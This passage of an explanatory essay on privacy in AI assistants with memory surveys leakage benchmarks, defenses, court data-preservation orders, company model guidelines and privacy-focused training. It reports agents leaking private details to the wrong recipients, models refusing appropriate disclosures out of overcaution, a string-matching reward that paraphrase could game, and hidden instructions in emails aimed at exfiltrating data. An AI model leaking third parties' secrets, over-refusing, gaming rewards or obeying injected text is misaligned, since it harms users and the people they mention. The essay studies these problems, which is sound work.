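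These rates are much higher than one should expect in everyday use, because the researchers worded the requests to encourage oversharing and kept only tasks on which a test agent had already leaked. The comparison between agents is more informative, but the test agent ran an OpenAI model, so the selected tasks may be especially hard for other OpenAI models.

Files and photographs may add to the problem. Wang and Zhang (2026) found in *MPCI-Bench* that GPT-4o, by then an old model, leaked sensitive information from images in 90.4% of the cases where sharing was inappropriate, and from text in 43.7%.

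*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over several tasks in a row. Its benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 986 sequences of four to eight tasks, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has a hidden list of the people who may know it, and an agent commits a violation if it sends the fact to anyone else. A separate judge scores how well the agent did the task.

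Depending on the model, agents got through 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks without a violation, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is close to what the formula for independent tasks predicts. With six tasks per sequence, the expected shares are

0.681^6 = 0.10 and 0.895^6 = 0.51

Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks occurred on tasks the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the task was completed would miss most of them.

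| Benchmark | What counts as a violation | Violations | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | The model states an inappropriate detail in any of its messages | 14.8–69.1% of details | Messages include 44.0–59.1% of necessary details |
| MemJoin | At least two of three answers state the whole inferred connection | 5.9–13.9% of cases | Agents complete 13.5–20.1% of cases |
| AgentCIScope | At least one protected detail reaches the wrong person | 32.5–94.4% of tasks | Agents complete 93.8–99.3% of tasks |
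| PrivacyBench | A fact reaches someone who is not on its list | 47.1–87.0% of sequences | Average score of 0.85–0.97 out of 1 |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because one is a share of details and another is a share of whole sequences. Within AgentCIScope, however, agents that were almost equally good at their tasks differed greatly in how much they leaked. Usefulness alone therefore doesn't determine how much an agent leaks, even if reducing leaks in a given model tends to make it somewhat less useful.

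### Storing less, for less time

According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user turns that setting on, and then shows a notice each time it saves one. Even with the setting on, it doesn't save government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status.

The audit by Jarin and colleagues suggests that this kind of restraint works but is easy to disrupt. Claude saved none of the invented people's identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, from ordinary conversations. When the details came in pasted text that also contained phrases like "remember this", it saved half of them. A forwarded email can easily contain such a phrase, even if the user only wanted a summary.

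Storing less also has drawbacks. An assistant that suggests recipes should remember a user's severe allergy, even though that is health data. Asking the user what to store makes sense here because she knows which facts she wants remembered and which she would rather repeat. But her consent doesn't cover what she shares about other people, such as her sister.

Expiry dates would remove entries that have outlived their use. Mireshghallah and colleagues did not test them directly, but in a related experiment they kept the number of necessary details in memory constant and gradually added unnecessary ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness stayed the same. Removing old entries should therefore reduce leaks with little loss of completeness, provided the software can identify which ones the user will still need. ChatGPT's background process keeps the note about Singapore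 accurate by changing its tense, but storage limitation would require a reason for keeping the note at all once the trip is over.

Jarin and colleagues also suggest keeping highly sensitive memories on the user's device, though they did not measure the effect. The company would then not hold a permanent copy. But if the model runs on the company's servers, the device still has to send a memory whenever the model uses it. Local storage therefore protects only memories that are not in use, and it would not have changed the letter to the landlord.

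### Deciding what the model may read

A company can also store a fact but keep it out of the prompt when it doesn't belong there. Yang and colleagues tried several defenses on their inferred connections. The table shows the results for A-Mem, the memory system that disclosed the most.

| Defense | Cases with disclosure | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Telling the model to protect privacy | 13.2% | 20.2% |
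| Masking personal details in the records | 0% | 5.2% |
| Removing the names and codes that link records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Retrieving one record instead of up to five | 0% | 13.2% |
| Having a second model filter the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

Masking eliminated disclosure but also made most of the tasks impossible. Removing the links was less disruptive, although the model refused all or part of a request twice as often. The filter looks best, but the researchers told it what each task permitted, and a real filter would have to work that out. It also improved task completion mainly on tasks that required leaving personal information out.

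A filter acts after the model has already read the private fact. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes deciding earlier, with a rule that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. The software labels every memory with the people who were present when it recorded it. It adds memory m to a conversation only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

where V is everyone who can see the conversation now and Aud(m) is the memory's original audience. If Bob tells the agent something in private, the agent can't use it in a group chat with Alice. It can use something from the group chat when it talks to Bob alone, because Bob was there. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

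In 79 invented scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the prompt. Liu points out that this result follows from the design and doesn't measure how well the design withstands attacks. The rule depends on the messaging system reporting the participants correctly, and it can block more than necessary. If two people each tell the agent the same thing privately, the agent still can't mention it when they are together.

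The rule does not handle the tenant's letter well. If she asks for a draft in a private chat, she is the only person present, so the software may give the model her diagnosis, and the model might include it in the letter. If the software counts the landlord as present, it withholds everything she has told the assistant in private, including the difficulty with stairs that the second letter needs to mention. Liu excludes the safety of an agent's actions from the rule's scope. An audience rule works better for an assistant that joins group conversations than for one that writes on a single person's behalf.

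Separate memories for each project work similarly, except that the user draws the boundaries. The tenant could keep one project for her health and another for her housing. This would have prevented the mistake in the first letter, but only if she had sorted her chats in March with a September letter in mind.

PrivacyFlow, a defense from Staab and colleagues, tries to judge each task individually. Before an agent acts, a planning model lists what information the agent would send and to whom. It considers what each recipient already knows and could work out, then approves the plan, cuts it down, blocks it or asks the user. A second model carries out the approved plan.

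This reduced violations on individual tasks by 53% to 80%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of sequences without a violation rose from 52.9% to 75.1%, while the usefulness score fell from 0.970 to 0.942. With DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 14.6% to 69.8%, but usefulness fell from 0.902 to 0.716. Simply instructing a model to protect privacy changed the share of tasks without a violation by at most 3.2 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it.

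PrivacyFlow takes 3.9 times as long with Gemini 3.8 Flash and uses 2.9 times as many tokens. It still depends on a model's judgment, and no software prevents the second model from departing from the plan. Asking the user can make up for poor judgment, but GPT-5.4 asked on 89.4% of tasks. A person who has to approve nearly every email may stop reading the requests, as people did with cookie notices. The simulated user in the experiment approved most of the requests.

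### When a company has to keep what a user deletes

Deletion conflicts with some reasons for keeping records. OpenAI may retain logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. Claude's incognito chats stay out of memory and training, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. A company that investigates fraud or abuse needs records that the people responsible would rather erase. Keeping records for a short, fixed period and a stated purpose fits the principle of storage limitation reasonably well.

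A court can remove the time limit. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The news organizations suing OpenAI wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and argued that people who had used it to get around paywalls might be deleting their chats.

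The order covered free accounts and most individual subscriptions, but not the Enterprise version of ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to users, but the district judge upheld the order in June. After the parties reached an agreement, OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already preserved. For more than four months, when users covered by the order deleted a chat, it disappeared from their view but OpenAI kept a copy.

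Courts routinely order the parties to a lawsuit to preserve evidence, and the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for legal claims. This order was unusual because it covered the private conversations of millions of people who had nothing to do with the case. Preserving only a random sample would have been more consistent with minimization. The court later took a similar approach to disclosure when it ordered OpenAI to give the news organizations 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although such text can still identify people.

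The order concerned chat logs, but a similar one could cover memories, which condense years of chats into a page or two. No setting or privacy policy can protect a user from such an order once the company has the data. Only defenses that keep a fact off the company's servers would help, but they also limit the assistant's memory the most.

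## Is respect for privacy part of aligned behavior?

An assistant with a useful memory holds facts that its user would not want everyone to read, and an agent with access to a user's inbox can read facts about everyone who has written to that user. Deleting all of these facts would make the software much less useful, so their privacy depends partly on what the model writes and to whom. For this reason, some researchers treat privacy as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want without harming others. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) argues that every message an agent sends involves a judgment about what is appropriate to share, and that users can trust an agent only if its decisions match what they want.

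People already rely on conduct to protect privacy. A secretary who handles an executive's mail will read about illnesses and divorces, and the executive doesn't black out the letters first. But a good secretary would also refuse if the executive asked for the new home address of a former employee who had complained of harassment. Likewise, to serve people well, a model has to keep its user's secrets and also take account of people who aren't using it.

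### Facts a model works out for itself

Cleaning the training data cannot stop a model from inferring things about people from text it reads later. In 2023 Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as age, income, occupation and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a way of turning across traffic that Melbourne is known for. Removing identifiers with software beforehand did not prevent such inferences, because clues like the hook turn are not identifiers and stay in the text.

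Several harmless details can add up to a sensitive one. Suppose 1 in 100 members of a group has a certain illness, and a woman's posts mention three things that are each five times as common among people with the illness as among the others. If the three are independent, the odds that she has the illness rise from 1 to 99 to

(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1.26

which is a probability of about 56%. A masking tool would find nothing to mask. The inference would also be wrong 44% of the time, and a recruiter who rejected a healthy applicant because of it would harm her just as much.

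Newer systems can identify people as well as infer their traits. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used language models to link pseudonymous accounts to named people or to other accounts. At best, their method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

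EU law covers some inferences about people. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing special category data, because the name indirectly reveals sexual orientation. The ruling applies to whoever processes the data, so it may bind a recruiter who asks an assistant to guess which applicants are ill.

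In a 2025 position paper, Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from the previous decade and argued that researchers had concentrated on whether models repeat training data and neglected more pressing risks, including inference, leaks from the model's context window, and agents that act for users. The results on memorization support this for most private people, whose details appear on too few pages for a model to reproduce reliably. Minimization can still help against inference, because a model needs text to infer from and a company that stores less text gives it less to use.

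A ban on inference would not work either. If a user describes numbness and blurred vision, a good assistant should recognize that these can be signs of multiple sclerosis and suggest seeing a doctor. The same inference is improper if a recruiter pastes in an applicant's emails and asks whether she is likely to be ill. The model has the same ability in both cases, so the difference must be in how it responds.

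### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. Anthropic's, published in January 2026, is called a constitution. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and was revised on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the revision widened the difference.

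The constitution lists "privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" among many values that Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help. It gives users firmer protection, because a business that builds a product on Claude cannot instruct it to help with illegal acts against the product's users, such as collecting their data without authorization. The constitution's few absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons capable of mass casualties, but none is specifically about privacy.

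OpenAI has had a specific privacy rule since its first Model Spec, published in May 2024. In that version, "Protect people's privacy" told the model not to provide private or sensitive information about people even if it was available somewhere online, which is close to Nissenbaum's objection to "public is public". Public figures had less protection, so the model could give a public official's office phone number, though not a personal one. The constitution has no comparable rule for public figures and leaves the distinction to Claude's judgment.

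In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also listed mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate, and committed to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 revision keeps these red lines but changes the explanation of root-level rules, which no user or business can override, to put more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Mowshowitz considers this a change for the worse, because OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and on protecting the order of authority among instructions.

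The most relevant addition for assistants with memory is the subsection "Consider context carefully". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes its main principle, that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. It should answer questions about how it used personal information fully and correctly, and must not claim to have deleted something unless it knows it has.

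The subsection explicitly calls for contextual integrity. In its example, a user who once told the model that she was pregnant later asks for a draft addressed to her colleagues, and the draft must not reveal the pregnancy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the pregnancy example has that weakness. The tenant who wants a ground-floor apartment is a harder case, because she has to reveal part of the private fact in her letter. KIberblick notes that OpenAI also acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the document.

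The two companies take different approaches to requests to compile a profile of someone. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Most people who ask for a stranger's current address have ordinary reasons, such as returning lost property or serving legal papers. A few are stalkers, who could do harm severe enough to justify refusing many of the others, or helping in some other way. Claude can reason this way without knowing which users are dangerous, but the result depends heavily on its estimate of how many are.

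OpenAI's red line on mass surveillance does not obviously apply to a search for one former partner. Its original privacy rule does apply, but that rule is about private information, and a profile can consist entirely of public information. The former partner's employer, running club and children's school may each be easy to find, and a stalker who has all three can work out where she will be on Tuesday evening. To prevent that, the model has to consider what the items reveal together and who is likely to receive them, as well as each item on its own.

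The treatment of third parties is most questionable when the user supplies the data. In an example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, graduation years and phone numbers. Under the spec, the model should comply, and refusing is a violation. OpenAI reasoned that the user already has the directory, so converting it adds little risk, and that the model should assume the user has the right to share it.

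That is sensible for a volunteer organizing a reunion. But a spreadsheet is much easier to feed into automatic dialing software than a PDF, just as court records became easier to exploit when courts put them online. OpenAI answered that the model often lacks the context to recognize such misuse and that the company may take other precautions, such as monitoring. This shifts the problem from the model's conduct to the company's surveillance of its users.

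### How developers can train for it

Telling a model to respect context is easier than measuring whether it does. ConfAIde, a 2023 test by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure this using contextual integrity. It began with simple questions about how sensitive different kinds of information are, then moved to stories in which one person confides in another who could gain something by telling a third. In the hardest part, models had to summarize a meeting without revealing a secret to someone who was not meant to know it. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would not, and ChatGPT in 57%. Both models are now obsolete, but the test's design influenced most later ones.

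Lan, Inan and colleagues moved from testing to training in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first instructed models to reason about which details a task required before answering. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Roughly, the score was

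(required items included ÷ all required items) − (restricted items included ÷ all restricted items)

The tenant's letter about renewing her lease should include the address, the rent and the length of the lease, and leave out her diagnosis and her sister's loan. A letter that contains all three required items and one of the two restricted ones, the diagnosis, scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. With only about 700 invented training examples, this method substantially reduced leaks in several models without making them much worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, an older test for agents.

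The program recognized the items by matching strings of text. A letter that replaced "multiple sclerosis" with "an incurable disease of the nervous system" could earn a perfect score while giving the landlord nearly the same information. Tamber and colleagues also object that a language model wrote the lists of required and restricted items, so no person judged whether sharing the items was appropriate.

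PrivacyAlign uses people's judgments in training. Language models generated its scenarios, each with a user, a request, 3 to 14 steps of searching through emails and other records, and a small store of memories. The researchers kept only scenarios in which a test agent leaked something sensitive. They recruited 599 people to compare two possible messages in each of 1,350 scenarios. The annotators marked whether each message leaked private information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better message, and explained why.

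In training, the model writes several new messages for the same request. A second language model, acting as a judge, reads the annotators' comments on the two original messages and uses them to compare the new ones in pairs, on a scale from −2 to +2. Each message's reward is its average margin over the others. If a message beats three rivals by 2, 1 and 1, its reward is

(2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.33

The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because language models tend to favor answers in certain positions. Tamber and colleagues report that small models trained this way improved strongly on both PrivacyAlign and older privacy tests for agents. The method can also outperform the more common approach, which trains a separate reward model on all the annotations and uses it to score new messages without using the comments on that particular request.

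One drawback is that the reward is relative, so if every message in a group leaks the diagnosis, the one that leaks least still gets a positive reward. The model should improve over many rounds, but a high reward does not mean a message was acceptable.

The evidence on omissions is also weaker than the evidence on leaks. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a message leaked 78.4% of the time and on whether it omitted something needed 75.8% of the time, which looks similar. But they marked only 16.5% of messages as omitting anything, so two people labeling at random at that rate would already agree in

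0.165² + 0.835² = 0.72

or 72% of cases. Cohen's κ, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions. The annotators did not see the emails and memories the agent had read, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other message contained the missing fact. Tamber and colleagues found that the majority's label was more reliable than the low κ implies. Still, a developer using such data should check that the model hasn't learned to protect privacy by leaving out what the recipient needs.

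### Judging correctly and acting correctly

A model can recognize that a disclosure would be wrong and still make it. In PrivacyLens, a 2024 test by Shao, Li and colleagues, a model reads about a situation, answers whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and then carries out a task in that situation. GPT-4 answered nearly all the questions correctly but leaked private information in about a quarter of its actions, even when instructed to protect privacy.

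Wang and Zhang measured something similar with images. Their benchmark pairs each image with one situation where sharing it is appropriate and another where it is not. When they asked GPT-4o to judge disclosures in agents' tasks, its scores imply that it approved only about 10% of the inappropriate ones. But when it carried out the tasks itself, it leaked information from the images in nine out of ten cases where sharing was inappropriate.

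A likely explanation is that a question about whether a disclosure is acceptable prompts the model to consider privacy, while a request for an email prompts it to write a complete and useful one. A model that gives excellent answers about its constitution or Model Spec may still send the background check to the hiring manager, so developers have to test what it sends.

### Does good conduct excuse unlimited collection?

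A developer could argue that it does not matter how many private facts it has collected if its model never reveals them. Regulators have partly accepted this argument. Canada's federal privacy commissioner allowed OpenAI to rely on implied consent for its later models partly because the company trains them to refuse requests for private information.

The argument fails for stored data. A model's respect for privacy does not stop an intruder from copying the raw corpus or a court from ordering a company to preserve its users' chats. It also offers little protection once a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can train the model to behave differently. In each case, someone can get the information without using the model as its developer intended.

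When a company has a good reason to hold personal data, however, the model's conduct can protect that data in ways that minimization cannot. The tenant wants her assistant to know about her illness, so a rule that limits the company to necessary data would allow the assistant to remember it. She also needs the assistant to keep the illness out of her letter. Minimization reduces the harm a model can do if it misbehaves, and good conduct protects the data that remains, so neither is a good reason for a developer to neglect the other.

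### Whose norms should the model follow?

In Norway, anyone can look up a neighbor's income in the tax authority's records, and the neighbor can see who looked. In many other countries, most people would consider this an intrusion. A single model used worldwide has to write for people in all of these places.

People also disagree within one country. In more than a fifth of PrivacyAlign's comparisons, annotators disagreed about whether a message leaked private information, even though the researchers had kept only pairs in which three language models agreed that at least one message did. Ordinary messages probably include more borderline cases. PrivacyAlign's scenarios began with first names from American birth records, so a model trained on them may learn norms that fit the United States better than other countries.

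Many benchmarks avoid the problem by leaving out disputed cases. Guo and colleagues, for example, used the same kind of filter as CIMemories, keeping only items that three simulated people with different attitudes to privacy all considered inappropriate to share. A high leak rate on such a test is a serious failing, because hardly anyone would defend the disclosures, but the test doesn't measure how well a model handles disputed cases.

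An assistant can ask users how to handle information about themselves, but a user's preference doesn't settle how to handle information about someone else, who is usually not there to consult. In that case, the assistant could reasonably start with the stricter of two plausible privacy norms, since the user can add a detail to a draft more easily than a recipient can forget it. This default needs exceptions for emergencies, such as when a paramedic needs the medication list of a patient from a very private family.

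### Has the theory become a checklist?

In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that much research on language models uses the terms of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They identify four essential claims of the theory: privacy is the appropriate flow of information, appropriate flows conform to norms, a full description of a flow needs all five parameters, and the norms need ethical assessment. Leaving some of these out can lead to wrong conclusions or badly designed protections. They add that language models may change their answers when a researcher rewords a question or reorders the options, so a test can measure the effect of the wording instead of the model's grasp of privacy.

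The last of the four claims is the hardest to build into a benchmark. A benchmark needs an answer key, which usually records what people or models already consider normal. If most annotators think it is normal for employers to search applicants' social media, a model trained on their answers will learn to help them do it. Nissenbaum would also ask whether the practice serves the purposes of hiring, and whom it harms.

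Tamber and colleagues offer a partial reply by having annotators explain their choices and giving those explanations to the judge. They argue that human judgment helps define violations as well as label them. That is a good reason to prefer annotators to a list of forbidden words, but it makes bad norms harder to avoid, because the standard becomes whatever the annotators accept.

Guo and colleagues use a different source of norms, checking each forbidden disclosure against the text of a law or privacy policy. Agents in their test violated broad provisions, such as the GDPR's requirement of a legal basis for processing, more often than rules about specific kinds of data, such as health records. Legal texts are more stable than annotators' opinions, but a lawful disclosure can still betray a friend's confidence.

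These weaknesses limit what a good score proves, but they matter much less for a bad score. An agent that sends a background check to the wrong person has failed under almost any interpretation of the theory.

### When caution becomes refusal

A model that refused every request involving a named person would leak very little, but it would be nearly useless to a biographer, a nurse or someone planning a funeral. Wang and Zhang's paired cases can reveal such overcaution because sharing is the right response in half of them. In the version with short stories, where the picture was needed to complete a task, three models made quite different errors. The percentages below are calculated from their reported scores.

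| Model | Appropriate disclosures rejected | Inappropriate disclosures approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5% | 16% |

GPT-4o would have looked best on a test that contained only inappropriate disclosures. GPT-5 made far fewer errors overall, which suggests that better judgment can reduce refusals without a matching increase in leaks. Newer models have since replaced both. These results also cover only the models' judgments, and GPT-4o did not follow its own when it acted.

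Refusing requests for personal data can also protect the wrong people. A politician's undisclosed business interests are personal data, and a journalist has good reason to compile them. A model that treated every such request like an attempt to find a former partner would help officials avoid scrutiny. Models need distinctions like OpenAI's original one between a public official's office number and personal number, but that one is too simple for the many people who are neither fully public nor fully private, such as a teacher who was briefly in the news ten years ago.

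### Discretion under pressure

To recreate the workplace pressure that can lead even careful people to make mistakes, Guo and colleagues collected ten patterns of request that had led agents to leak private information. One is a request for a briefing that the recipient can understand without any other document, which encourages the agent to include nearby private details. Another is a request for a reusable template, in which the agent leaves a real client's information. None of the requests is explicitly for protected information, and an ordinary manager could make any of them.

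When the researchers ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points. If leaks had been independent across runs, even the best agent's rate would have risen from 32.5% to about 86%. The smaller rise suggests that an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, as with GPT-5's leaks from memory. More training on those kinds of tasks may therefore help, but rerunning the agent will not.

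An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page in the hope that an agent will read them and send back private data. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec treats manipulation by third parties as one of its main categories of risk. Training can make an agent more resistant to these attacks, but it cannot guarantee privacy the way a program that never loads the private data can.

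OpenAI supplements the model's own discretion with other safeguards in its most independent products. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes always-on agents, called dots, that work across the apps a user connects. Users can set rules for their dots, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. This check helps for the same reason that a bank has a second employee approve a large transfer. But if the checker is another language model with similar training, both may miss the same problems.

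### Watching for danger

Companies also monitor users' conversations with their assistants to catch people who are planning violence, fraud or other serious harm. This conflicts with minimization, because a company cannot investigate a conversation it has deleted. Some dangers are also visible only over time. A person might plan a crime across twenty chats that each look harmless.

The minimization rule forbids keeping everything in case it proves useful, so a company needs a way to select what to keep. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep chats for up to two years if its software had flagged them as violating its rules, and to keep the software's scores for up to seven. Most other chats were to be deleted much sooner if the user had opted out of training. This compromise is reasonable only if the flags are accurate, which is difficult to achieve when the dangers are rare.

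Suppose people have a billion conversations with an assistant in a day and one in a million is truly dangerous. A detector that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 dangerous conversations
999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 harmless ones

These figures are invented, but any detector for rare events has this problem. The company would keep about a thousand innocent conversations for each dangerous one, and many would be about violence in fiction or the user's own fears. A second automated check that cleared 99% of the false alarms before anything went into long-term storage would leave about 10,000 of them. A company can therefore minimize data without monitoring less, by checking more carefully before it keeps a record or shows it to an employee.

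A company also has to decide who else should learn what it has found. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user whose chats described violence. Staff considered informing the police but concluded that the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 the user carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI still had the information, and the dispute afterwards was about the threshold for passing it on. Contextual integrity is better suited to that question than minimization, and Nissenbaum's example of a doctor reporting an infectious disease shows that it can favor disclosure. A lower threshold would also lead companies to report more people who only wrote about violence, and might discourage others from telling an assistant about thoughts they need help with.

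Neither company leaves this decision to the model. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a frightened user says that someone is standing outside the house late at night. The model should urge the user to call emergency services, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to contact the police itself. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out reporting people's wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization, at least for now, because Claude's judgment is not yet reliable enough and society has no established practice for such reports.

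These limits make sense while agents still misjudge who should receive a hiring update. They also mean human staff must be able to see what agents are doing. The revised Model Spec therefore requires models to support oversight and make their actions easy to follow. But a detailed log of an agent's work in someone's inbox contains the private messages of everyone who wrote to that person. A company could record which tools the agent used and whom it contacted, and store the contents of messages only when a check finds a problem. It would then sometimes lack the evidence to explain a failure the checks missed.
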